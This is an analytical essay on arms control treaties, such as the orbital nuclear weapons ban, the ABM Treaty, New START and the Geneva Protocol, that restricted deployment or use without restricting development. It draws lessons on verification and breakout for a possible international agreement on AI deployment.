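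Faster analysis of warning data could give a leader more time to think, so a careful government might adopt it for safety. It could also make human control nearly meaningless. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five. If Petrov had learned to treat the system as more reliable than people, he might have passed the warning on as genuine, even though a human was still in the loop. Outsiders can't measure that kind of trust, and the 2024 statement does not address it.

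States have a strong reason to prepare attacks on rivals' nuclear command systems, whatever they have promised, because disabling a rival's ability to launch during a war might save millions of lives in the attacker's country if it worked. These preparations also look much like ordinary spying. But states have a reason for restraint too, because a rival that feared losing contact with its missiles might launch them early or give local commanders permission to fire. That danger could make an unverified ban worth having in peacetime, though a government that already expected a nuclear attack would have much less reason to observe it.

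## The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

The closest precedent for an AI deployment agreement is the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted for decades although neither could fully verify the other's compliance. Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids its parties to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit around the Earth or to station them elsewhere in space. It doesn't forbid designing such weapons, building them or storing them on the ground, and the treaty gives no party a right to inspect another's satellites.

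As far as anyone has shown, no state has broken the ban. How encouraging that is for AI depends on why it held.

### Why Kennedy gave up inspection

In 1960, President Eisenhower proposed banning nuclear weapons in space and asked for "appropriate verification". American negotiators in those years usually insisted on inspectors, and the Soviet Union routinely refused them, as Porteous (2025) recounts in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*.

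John F. Kennedy reopened the question in *NSAM 156* (Kennedy, 1962), a memorandum to his senior officials that told the State Department to organise a committee to find a way to keep working for disarmament in space. Its members had to be senior enough to know about "all our programs in this area". The committee therefore included the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the spy satellites and which the government kept secret until 1992.

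The committee unanimously advised Kennedy to oppose any ban on weapons in space. Inspectors who got close to American spacecraft might learn what the spy satellites could do. The available instruments could miss a small warhead even before launch, and once a warhead was in orbit the United States had no way to detect it.

These were good reasons not to want inspection, but they counted against a ban only if it had to include inspection. In a July memo, Kennedy asked "whether our position on insistence on inspection must be maintained on all subjects" and requested a study of what American intelligence could detect by itself. That month, Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific, damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit.

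Porteous reads Kennedy's choice as pragmatic, since the alternative to an imperfect agreement was no agreement. Kennedy also gave up little, because Washington didn't want the weapon. The Air Force had proposed a spaceplane that could carry nuclear bombs into orbit, but the Pentagon cancelled it before its first tests. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* (2005), American officials preferred smaller, more accurate warheads and worried that a huge one might come down by accident. A paper released by the NRO quotes an official statement that nothing would stimulate a Soviet effort to arm space more than an American commitment to do so, and that the United States would not make that commitment.

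In October 1962, Kaysen, a White House aide, told the agencies that Kennedy had approved recommendations on a separate arms control measure for space. In September 1963, the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that his government, too, had been "very wary" of inspection demands. Garthoff replied that the United States would not make any, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly proposed a joint declaration. Both sides agreed to do without inspection, which removed Coe and Vaynman's problem that inspection can reveal too much.

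American officials still argued about the wording. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes an 8 October meeting about why the United States had proposed banning "weapons of mass destruction" instead of "nuclear weapons". Somebody, apparently in the Defense Department, wanted to leave room for nuclear anti-satellite weapons in orbit. Paul Nitze, who would later define adequate verification for the Senate, conceded that nobody had a clear idea why the United States needed this ambiguity. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said the United States had better stay out of the arrangement if it was not ready to confirm that the phrase covered all nuclear weapons.

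Kennedy preferred a United Nations resolution to a formal agreement, partly to avoid trouble with Congress. The General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation on 17 October 1963, and negotiators later used its language in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty.

The officials who accepted the ban did not expect it to be safe in all circumstances. Rusk wrote that unforeseen events might make additional assurance desirable, and the committee's deputies said they would have to reconsider if inspection became essential to American security. One of Kennedy's advisers said that the appearance of 100 to 500 objects in orbit would be "a reason to worry". Even the lower figure was about four times the number of satellites in orbit at the time of Starfish Prime. The adviser assumed that any violation worth worrying about would be large and easy to notice.

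### What the United States could detect

The 1963 resolution was not legally binding, so the United States did not have to verify it. Turning it into a treaty raised the question of verification again. The negotiators provided for reciprocal visits to bases on the Moon and for observation of launches by mutual agreement, but not for inspection in Earth orbit. American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement, according to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit*, a history based on Johnson administration archives.

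The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty but correctly objected in September 1966 that the United States could not verify whether an orbiting object carried a weapon of mass destruction. A Pentagon memo the following February expressed very high confidence in detecting launches but said that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify.

The administration answered in a December 1966 paper that anticipated Nitze's standard by two decades. The paper argued that one bomb in orbit would not upset the strategic balance, and that a useful system would need many weapons and a large supporting organisation, which the Soviet Union could hardly conceal. The United States therefore needed to learn only enough about Soviet activities to act before the Soviet Union gained a strategic advantage, and it could already do that. A later memo to the defence secretary acknowledged that a small number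 of weapons could go undetected. In terms of the inequality $t_d + t_r < t_b$, detection could be slow because the violation would take a long time to become dangerous.

The United States had few ways to investigate a suspicious satellite. It planned a small inspection craft, Program 922, and considered fitting it with detectors for nuclear material, but cut the funding during the Vietnam War before the first flight. Its two anti-satellite missile systems carried nuclear warheads. One needed five hours to respond and reached only low orbits, and the other needed 36 hours of tracking data. Neither could have stopped a surprise attack from orbit, so the United States would have relied mainly on deterrence in response to a violation.

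The treaty did constrain the United States at least once. When The New York Times reported in June 1967 that the Pentagon was planning a nuclear-armed missile defence in orbit, State Department lawyers concluded internally that the system would violate Article IV. It would have stationed nuclear weapons in space permanently, and nobody could have told whether they were for defence or attack.

### A missile that stopped short of a full orbit

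The Soviet Union, meanwhile, was testing a missile that closely resembled the prohibited weapon. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls towards its target on a predictable arc. The Soviet system put its warhead into a low orbit, about 100 miles up, and fired a braking rocket to bring it down before it completed a full orbit. Americans called it a fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS.

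The low path kept the warhead below the horizon of the American early-warning radars for most of the flight. The missile could also approach from the south, whereas those radars faced the Arctic. Flight tests began in December 1965, and the first unit entered service in August 1969. The Soviet Union built 18 silos for the missile.

Defence Secretary Robert McNamara announced the tests on 3 November 1967, less than a month after the Outer Space Treaty entered into force. A reporter warned that headlines would describe a three-minute bomb, because the braking rocket fired only about three minutes before impact and nobody could identify the target until then. McNamara explained why he was not alarmed (*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967).

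The missile was a poor weapon. Putting a warhead into orbit took extra power, so the rocket could carry only a fraction of its usual payload, and accuracy fell even more. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the error at more than three miles, meaning about half the warheads would miss by more than that. McNamara said the system could not reliably destroy American missiles in their silos. It made sense only against unprotected targets that could escape if warned, chiefly bombers on the ground.

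Destroying the roughly 40 bomber bases would take a substantial number of warheads, and McNamara said one bomb was "of no value" to the Soviet Union. He also saw no reason for the Soviets to leave the weapons in orbit, where they would be exposed to attack, give additional warning and break the treaty. The arithmetic supports him, because a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes while the planet turns beneath it, and most passes miss any particular base. A force able to strike all 40 bases at any moment would need many times 40 satellites.

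The United States also had a countermeasure nearly ready. After several years of development, it had begun operational use of over-the-horizon radar, which could detect the launches, within the previous 60 days. McNamara expected the radar to restore about 15 minutes of warning, enough to get some of the bombers into the air. Even with "no warning at all", the United States could still absorb a surprise attack and destroy the attacker.

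McNamara may have made the warning system sound more reliable than it was. In *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, Hughes (1967) had told the secretary of state in August that the United States could not detect a FOBS attack, and that he expected a satellite system to make detection possible in 1970. The new radar may explain some of the difference, since it became operational after Hughes wrote. But McNamara also said that the radar had tracked Soviet launches for years as a test system, which is harder to reconcile with Hughes's note. McNamara's confidence in retaliation did not depend on which of them was right about detection.

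McNamara's legal argument was weaker than his military one. He said the Soviet Union had agreed not to place warheads in "full orbit", so a fractional orbit broke no promise. But Article IV does not contain the word "full". Edward Welsh, executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, objected the next day that a craft is in orbit once it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if it comes down early.

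A White House staff memo, filed with the McNamara transcript, gave a simpler argument that the Soviet tests were lawful. There was no evidence that the test vehicles carried nuclear warheads, and the treaty did not forbid developing or testing a system that could carry them. The memo advised officials to play down the difference between partial and full orbits, since the Soviet missile could clearly complete several full orbits. A State Department cable added that even a test with a live warhead would be lawful if it did not complete an orbit, and so would deploying space weapons at bases on the ground.

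Washington had political reasons to read the treaty narrowly. The Space Review's history says the administration did so mainly because it needed Soviet help in finishing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a far more important agreement. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* adds that the same reading protected American interceptors, which would carry nuclear warheads into space only in wartime. It calls Article IV a "very narrow carve-out" that banned an expensive and impractical way of basing weapons.

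The Soviet Union therefore kept a lawful breakout force for more than thirteen years, with warheads it could have put into full orbit whenever it chose. The United States could tolerate a force of that size because the Soviet Union had 18 single-warhead missiles for about 40 bomber bases, and the United States had hundreds of other weapons with which to retaliate.

The ban on placement did not get rid of the missiles. Soviet designers developed submarine-launched missiles that could carry out a surprise attack more stealthily, and American satellites became able to detect launches by their heat. SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting the missiles themselves, then required the Soviet Union to destroy 12 of the 18 silos and convert the rest. The Senate never ratified SALT II, but both sides informally observed it, and the last of the missiles left service in February 1983.

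The idea has since returned. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented Sarmat, a new heavy missile that seemed able to reach the United States by the southern route, and Washington did not accuse Russia of violating Article IV. In 2022, the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board met in secret to discuss fractional orbital systems that Russia and China were developing.

### The breakout objection

The United States gave the clearest official statement of the case against such bans. In February 2008, Russia and China proposed a treaty that would forbid placing any weapon in space, nuclear or not, and using or threatening force against objects there. Rocca (2008) sent the American reply, *Letter dated 19 August 2008 from the Permanent Representative*, to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva as document CD/1847.

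Its paragraph 25 contains the breakout objection. Because the draft banned only placement, a party "could build a breakout capability" without violating it. A state could research orbital anti-satellite weapons, manufacture them and store them in a warehouse. It could even test them by launching one on a suborbital path towards one of its own satellites. When it chose to break the treaty, it would need only to launch the weapons it had already built.

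The paper identified another gap, which a state could exploit without a breakout. The draft placed no limit on developing or deploying anti-satellite weapons on the ground, at sea or in the air, provided deploying them did not count as a threat. A ban on space-based weapons would achieve little if ground-based ones could do the same job. In January 2007, China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a ground-launched missile, creating an estimated 35,000 pieces of debris. On the American reading, the draft would have permitted that test.

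Washington also had other reasons to dislike the draft. The paper noted that for thirty years the United States had opposed any agreement restricting its military use of space, and that this one would forbid missile interceptors in orbit. Washington would almost certainly have rejected even a version that closed the breakout gap. Its objection to the gap is still sound. The same objection applies even to Article IV, which Washington supports, because that article does not stop a state from stockpiling nuclear weapons designed for orbit.

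Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told the conference in March 2009 that preventing weapons in space would be easier than getting rid of stockpiles afterwards, which was the sponsors' main argument (UN Geneva, 2009). This is a good reason to act early, but the breakout objection remains because the draft permitted stockpiles on the ground. In August, Russia and China submitted a paper responding to comments on their draft, according to a later UN Geneva report (2009).

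In *Letter dated 10 June 2014 from the Permanent Representative*, Borodavkin and Wu (2014) sent the conference a revised draft that met several complaints. The draft counted a device as placed in space even if it followed only part of an orbit, so it would have covered the Soviet missile. It also provided for an organisation that could investigate disputes, decide that a violation had occurred and refer unresolved cases to the United Nations. Amendments would need consensus rather than the simple majority required by the earlier draft.

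The sponsors did not change their position on the main point, and the new draft still contained no ban on developing, producing or storing space weapons. It recognised the need for verification but left it to a possible later protocol. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space* (2014) reported no new elements at first glance, despite changes to every article.

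The American paper supplies part of a better reply than Lavrov's. Rocca accepts that a ban on placement indirectly prevents tests in orbit. A country could still break out of the ban with a stored weapon, but a weapon that has never operated in orbit may not work there, and a cautious general would hesitate to stake a war on it. The country would also have to launch the weapon, probably along with many others, and rivals would see the launches.

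However, Britt (2024), in *The PPWT and Ongoing Challenges to Arms Control in Space*, points out that seeing an object in orbit does not reveal its purpose. A satellite that can approach and repair another can also disable it, so a state might test much of what it needs for a weapon while claiming a peaceful purpose. Some people argue that disguising a weapon would add too much weight and expense, but Britt considers it unwise for a treaty to rely on an adversary's unwillingness to spend more. Britt also warns that a ban would reward states for mixing weapons with civilian equipment, making the two harder to tell apart.

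The two sides have hardly moved since. In May 2025, China and Russia again called for negotiations based on their draft, in a joint statement published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, reports that the United States voted against that year's General Assembly resolution on preventing an arms race in space because it mentioned the draft, which the United States called "a failure". The Trump administration is also pursuing Golden Dome, a missile defence that would include interceptors in orbit. Raju notes that this would be the first time a state had openly deployed weapons there. A ban on placing weapons in space would now require the United States to give up a system it wants, which the 1967 ban did not.

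### Russia's alleged nuclear weapon

In February 2024, the United States disclosed an intelligence finding that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Putin denied intending to put nuclear weapons in space. In April, Japan and the United States asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution (Kuramitsu, 2024, *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*).

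Russia's ambassador argued that the resolution did not go far enough and hid Western reluctance to keep all weapons out of space. A Russian-Chinese amendment to cover every kind of weapon had failed with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, replied that Russia would not have vetoed the resolution if it had no plans to deploy nuclear weapons in orbit.

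Even if the American charge is correct, Russia has not necessarily broken Article IV. Developing the weapon is lawful, and Russia would violate the article when it put the weapon in orbit with a nuclear device on board. Other states can complain about the preparations, but they cannot call them a breach. An AI agreement that restricted deployment but not training would leave states in the same position if they discovered that another state had secretly trained a model.

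The weapon also undermines the reasoning of American officials in 1966, who accepted that a few bombs could escape detection because bombing cities or airfields from orbit would take many. An anti-satellite weapon may need to explode only once. Porteous cites a study by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which found that a single low-yield explosion could disable all unhardened satellites in low Earth orbit within weeks to months. About 90 per cent of satellites are in low orbit. The attacker would lose its own satellites there too, so the weapon makes most sense for a state that depends on them less than its enemies do.

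The warning sign that Kennedy's adviser relied on has also lost its value. More than 9,500 satellites were in orbit in 2024, and commercial operators routinely add hundreds more. A state would need to hide only one launch among them rather than 100.

Recent proposals try to make inspection in orbit practical. Porteous suggests agreed rules for approaching another country's satellite, notice of any nuclear material on board, and sensors that would detect a warhead without revealing the satellite's other secrets. Porteous believes the technical obstacles are gone and only political ones remain.

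Experts who met in Geneva in May 2026 were more cautious. GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), a summary by one of the organisers, describes verification as challenging but increasingly feasible. An inspector satellite could look for gamma rays from a warhead without the owner's help. The number of rays it collects, $N$, depends on the time it watches, $t$, and its distance, $d$, roughly as

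$$N \propto \frac{t}{d^2}.$$

An inspecting satellite ten times farther away would need at least 100 times as long to collect the same signal, and background radiation and shielding would make detection harder. Moving closer saves time, but the suspect satellite's owner may mistake the approach for an attack. X-ray imaging needs two satellites lined up on either side of the suspect one, so it would be practical only if the owner agreed to the inspection.

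Few participants thought that states would negotiate a formal verification protocol in the present political climate. Pooling government and commercial tracking data had more support, though the data would show where a satellite is but not what it carries. Many thought verification would be most valuable as a deterrent, because a state that expected discovery might not deploy the weapon. Others wanted to make the weapon less useful by hardening satellites or spreading their work across more satellites. That approach resembles the over-the-horizon radar of 1967, which protected US bombers without Soviet cooperation.

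### Which of the conditions hold for AI

Fear of inspection brought the United States and the Soviet Union together, and governments have almost the same fear about AI. They guard their data centres and models much as they guarded spy satellites, and a ban without inspectors would let them keep these secret. But this only explains why states might sign such a ban. Kennedy's advisers thought a ban on orbital nuclear weapons was tolerable without inspectors because of the characteristics of those weapons, and most of the facts they relied on do not hold for AI.

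The superpowers could renounce bombs in orbit because they had better ways to deliver them. States have no comparable substitute for the most capable AI, which they want for their economies as well as their armies. The orbital ban is the best precedent for forbidding uses from which a state would gain little, such as automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It is a poor precedent for restricting AI in cyberattacks and AI research, where the forbidden system might be the best one available.

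Small violations of the orbital ban were also harmless in 1967. Whether small violations of an AI agreement would be harmless depends on how the AI is used. Rivals could reasonably hope to notice a million copies of a model doing research, as Kennedy's adviser hoped to notice 100 new objects in orbit. A single copy advising a weapons laboratory is closer to the nuclear anti-satellite weapon, because one could be enough to do harm.

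A country had to launch a missile to violate Article IV, and the United States could detect the launch. The owner of a stored model only has to load a file onto chips that may already be running something else, so breakout could be both faster and harder to detect. A ban on placing weapons in orbit also leaves them unproven, whereas a developer under a deployment ban can still run a model through realistic tasks in the laboratory for months. The owner can therefore know fairly well what the model will do before deciding to cheat.

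McNamara's final assurance was that the United States could retaliate even after a surprise attack. Nuclear powers can still give the same assurance about most things that AI might do to them today. They could not give it if a secret model could disable their command systems or otherwise give its owner a decisive advantage. States without nuclear weapons are less able to retaliate in either case.

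The radar is a somewhat encouraging precedent for supporters of deployment agreements. The United States had been working on it for years when the Soviet tests became public, and the treaty did not prevent that work. A deployment agreement that permits training would similarly let each side use its own models to find and repair weaknesses in its power grids and military networks before a rival could exploit them. Each side would have to finish the repairs in time, though. The United States had nearly four years between the first test of the Soviet missile and the first operational unit.

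## Bans on stationing, deployment and use on Earth

Five other agreements restricted where states could put weapons, how many they could deploy or whether they could use them, but mostly left states free to build and store them. The treaties on Antarctica and the seabed covered places where few generals wanted weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, New START and the Geneva Protocol covered weapons that armies wanted, so they are better evidence of how an AI agreement might fare.

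### Antarctica and the seabed

The US Navy took 13 ships and 4,700 men to Antarctica in 1946 to train for war in extreme cold, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired warning shots at a British party at Hope Bay. Twelve states, including both superpowers, nevertheless signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. The text, printed in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), allows only peaceful activity south of 60° South. It bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. The United States had at first wanted to allow nuclear explosions after notice and consultation.

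The Antarctic Treaty still lets armed forces send people and equipment to Antarctica for science, and warships keep their rights on the high seas there. The US Navy ran a nuclear reactor at McMurdo Station from 1962 to 1972, which was lawful because the treaty bans nuclear explosions and radioactive waste dumps but not reactors. The treaty does not limit weapons outside Antarctica.

The Antarctic Treaty's inspection rights are among the strongest in arms control. Observers have "complete freedom of access at any time" to the whole continent, including all stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft unloading there. States must announce their expeditions, stations and military personnel in advance. The Soviet Union refused inspectors almost everywhere else, but it could accept them in Antarctica because it had nothing to hide there. Countries have inspected one another's stations since the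 1960s, and none has found a military base. Equipment with both civilian and military uses is harder to check. For example, an inspector who sees a satellite dish at a research station can't tell whether an army also receives its data.

The Seabed Treaty, which opened for signature in 1971, arose from a similar worry about weapons being placed in an empty region. Pentagon advisers had considered putting large missiles in silos on the ocean floor, or on crawling vehicles controlled by cable. According to NTI's *Seabed Treaty*, states may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed more than twelve miles from shore, or build installations there designed to store, test or launch them. Coastal states are exempt within their own twelve-mile zones. The treaty does not cover conventional weapons or missile submarines.

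The Soviet Union's 1969 draft went much further. It would have banned every military use of the seabed beyond twelve miles, including the sensors the United States used to listen for Soviet submarines. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the United States considered the sensors essential and argued that nobody could verify such a broad ban. It therefore gave up weapons it had not built but kept the seabed equipment it was using.

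States may observe one another's activities on the seabed without interfering. If an observer has doubts, it must first consult the state responsible, then seek an agreed inspection, and finally go to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto. American officials thought these measures were enough because any installation for nuclear weapons would be large and hard to conceal, and because one or two weapons would not be worth breaking the treaty for. They had defended the orbital ban in almost the same way.

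One clause requires a state that finds an object whose owner it can't identify to ask other countries in the region about it, and allows the state to inspect the object itself if they can't name the owner. An AI treaty would need a procedure like this far more often, since the victim of a cyberattack may not know for months which state was behind it and has no physical object to inspect.

Review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989 found the Seabed Treaty effective, and no violation has come to light. This is weak evidence that such bans work, because submarines had already made nuclear weapons on the seabed unattractive. A submarine can carry the same missile and is harder to target than a seabed silo because it moves.

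### Missile defence and the radars it needed

The superpowers had stronger reasons to want missile defences. By the late 1960s, both were developing interceptors to destroy incoming nuclear missiles, but each feared that the other's defences would force it to build more missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned them from defending their whole territory. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 launchers per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site.

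The treaty's limits on launchers and interceptors applied only to those deployed at launch sites, so either side could have built thousands of interceptors and kept them in storage. The negotiators dealt with the risk that one side would suddenly deploy such a stockpile by controlling other parts of the system that were harder to produce quickly.

A nationwide defence needed huge radars to track warheads and guide interceptors. These radars took years to build, and satellites could easily see the construction. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, where they would be less useful for directing a defence of the interior. It also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, and it forbade tests of ordinary air-defence missiles against strategic ones. Each side monitored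 the other with satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to monitor.

Laboratory research stayed lawful, partly because satellites couldn't observe it. In practice, the ban on development applied from about the stage of field testing, when satellites could observe the work.

The radar rules lengthened $t_b$ in the test for adequate verification, $t_d + t_r < t_b$. A state with a stockpile of interceptors would still have needed years to build the radars, during which its rival could have responded.

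The Soviet Union broke these rules near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction there, far from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. It let members of the US Congress visit the site in 1987, and the United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic arms while the radar stood. In October 1989, six years after the radar was spotted, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that it broke the treaty. The Soviet Union dismantled the radar, which had never entered service.

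The two sides made little use of the defences they were allowed. The United States spent about $6 billion on a site in North Dakota, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the day after it became fully operational in 1975. The Soviet Union kept interceptors around Moscow.

American interest in missile defence revived in 1983, when President Reagan announced a large research programme. Two years later, his administration argued that the treaty allowed tests of space weapons based on new physical principles, such as lasers. Senators who had approved the treaty disagreed, and Congress refused to fund tests that the traditional reading prohibited, though the programme still spent billions of dollars on research.

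In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Work on interceptor silos in Alaska started within days of the treaty's end in June 2002, and the first interceptor was in its silo by July 2004. The treaty had protected the Soviet Union and later Russia fairly well against secret cheating, but it could not stop the United States from building a missile defence once it decided to.

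For AI, the closest equivalents of the radars are large data centres and the factories that make advanced chips. Both take years to build and are hard to hide. An agreement that monitored them could give warning of a large deployment even if it did not restrict training. It would give much less warning if a state already had the data centres for civilian business, because civilian and military models can run on the same chips. The Soviet Union had no comparable civilian reason for a radar like the one at Krasnoyarsk.

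### New START and the warheads in storage

New START, which took effect in February 2011, came closest to regulating weapons held in reserve. The United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The treaty did not limit stored warheads, but it allowed each side only 800 launchers, including empty ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that this limit was meant to prevent either side from rapidly expanding its deployed force. A stored warhead is of little use without a missile or bomber to carry it, just as a stored model is of little use without chips to run it.

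The two governments exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when they moved missiles, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. These checks did not cover stored warheads or reveal how warheads were designed.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines. Loading the submarines would take many months because they would have to return to port in turn. Up to 800 weapons are available for bombers, and crews could load the hundreds stored at bomber bases within days or weeks. Loading the bombers would not have broken New START's warhead limit, which counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried.

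The American reserve totals some 1,600 or 1,700 warheads, slightly more than the treaty's entire limit. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers. If both sides loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double.

Both sides tolerated this. Each had enough warheads on submarines at sea to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so several hundred extra bombs would not have given either a decisive advantage. Each could also load its own reserve in reply. Such reserves can make a limit easier to accept, because a state can respond if its rival cheats. Stored AI models might have the same effect if rivals' models were of similar quality. But governments had decent estimates of each other's warheads, whereas they might know almost nothing about a model that a rival had never deployed.

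Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine and ended the exchange of data, and the United States responded in kind. Even so, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. Without inspectors, it concluded that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. An excess that small made no military difference, and the American government did not treat it as an emergency.

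The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its main limits informally for another year, but without verification. Donald Trump first called this a good idea but never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). On the day the treaty expired, Trump opposed keeping the limits and asked for a better deal, according to *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (PBS News, 2026). Six days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Moscow would respect the limits as long as Washington did.

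The reserve became a bargaining tool almost immediately. On 6 February, the American under-secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that the United States had "non-deployed nuclear capacity" it could use if the president ordered it. According to the Russian state news site Vesti (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said in July that the United States was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to draw on the reserve and re-equip some aircraft for nuclear weapons.

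Since then, neither side has shown public signs of loading its reserve on a large scale. The reasons may have little to do with the old treaty. Podvig, an analyst quoted by Michigan Public (2026), thinks the war in Ukraine has left Russia short of money and not very interested in a larger arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) explains that a Pentagon review may put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, which would weaken the case for expansion. The review would also give smaller, tactical nuclear weapons a larger role.

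Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They set no date for it and announced no talks on a new treaty, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Any restraint now depends on each government's own plans and its guesses about its rivals' plans, with no inspections to correct those guesses.

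### Gas and germs under the Geneva Protocol

Unlike these treaties, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of a weapon that armies already had in large quantities. After gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, the protocol prohibited the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. It did not forbid states from developing, producing or storing these weapons, and it included no inspections, complaints procedure or penalties.

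France, Britain and the Soviet Union, among others, joined with reservations. They would be bound only towards other parties, and no longer towards an enemy if it or its allies broke the protocol. These reservations turned a ban on use into a promise not to use the weapons first. They also gave every army an accepted reason to keep a stockpile of gas, which it would need in order to retaliate.

Countries continued to develop and produce chemical and biological weapons while the protocol banned their use. German chemists discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin in the late 1930s, and Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun during the Second World War. Tabun was far deadlier than anything in Allied stocks, and the Allies didn't know it existed. The United States, which had signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975, produced more than 100,000 tonnes of older agents. Britain tested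 anthrax bombs on a Scottish island in 1942.

Yet armies did not use gas as a weapon on the battlefields of Europe in that war. They came close by accident in December 1943, when German bombers hit an American ship carrying mustard gas to the Italian port of Bari. The United States had brought the gas so it could retaliate if Germany used gas first.

Elsewhere, the protocol failed badly. Italy sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian troops and civilians in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used chemical and biological weapons in China. In the 1980s, Iraq attacked Iranian forces with mustard gas and nerve agents, and in March 1988 its chemical attack on Halabja killed thousands of Kurdish civilians.

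Iraq was a party to the protocol but used gas anyway, as United Nations investigators confirmed in 1984 and again in later years. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but imposed no sanctions on Iraq for it, because several powerful governments preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one. The failure to punish use led directly to more development. Iran, which was also a party, started a chemical weapons programme during the war, as it later acknowledged.

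### Why armies in Europe held back

Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation for the European restraint, and the list of victims supports it. Ethiopia, China and the Kurds could not retaliate with gas, and neither could Iran when the Iraqi attacks began. Britain and Germany could gas each other's cities. Winston Churchill publicly threatened to do so in 1942 if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, and Franklin Roosevelt made a similar threat the following year.

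Another reason Germany held back its nerve agents was that its leaders wrongly assumed the Allies secretly had them too. According to postwar accounts, the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make them. An AI developer with a hidden model could make the same mistake about its rivals, but nobody should design a treaty that depends on it.

Fear of retaliation doesn't explain every case. By 1945, the German leadership had little left to lose and still did not use its tabun. Japan had little ability to retaliate against the United States late in the war, yet Roosevelt reportedly rejected a proposal to gas the Japanese garrison on Iwo Jima, where almost 7,000 Americans then died.

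Gas was also less useful than its reputation suggests. It depended on the wind, trained soldiers could protect themselves with masks, and it contaminated ground that an advancing army wanted to cross. In July 1944, Churchill asked his military planners to study using gas on Germany and told them to ignore moral objections, which he considered absurd. They advised against using gas because it was unlikely to be decisive and would invite retaliation.

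In the same war, governments that kept a ban on a weapon of doubtful value broke their rules on submarines, which suggests that military value mattered a great deal. Under a 1936 protocol, submarines were not to sink merchant ships without first bringing the crew and passengers to safety. Germany, Britain and the United States had accepted this, but the rule would have made submarines, a weapon that might win the war, nearly useless against shipping. Germany soon abandoned it, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

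Moral aversion is the hardest explanation to test. Roosevelt seems to have felt it sincerely. Some people have suggested that Hitler was reluctant to use gas in battle because he had been gassed in 1918, but his regime murdered more than a million people with gas in its camps. Aversion may have mattered more in the years before the war. Officers who expected never to use gas first had little reason to build their plans around it, so their armies were poorly prepared to attack with it when war came. The ban may therefore be part of the reason gas had little military value.

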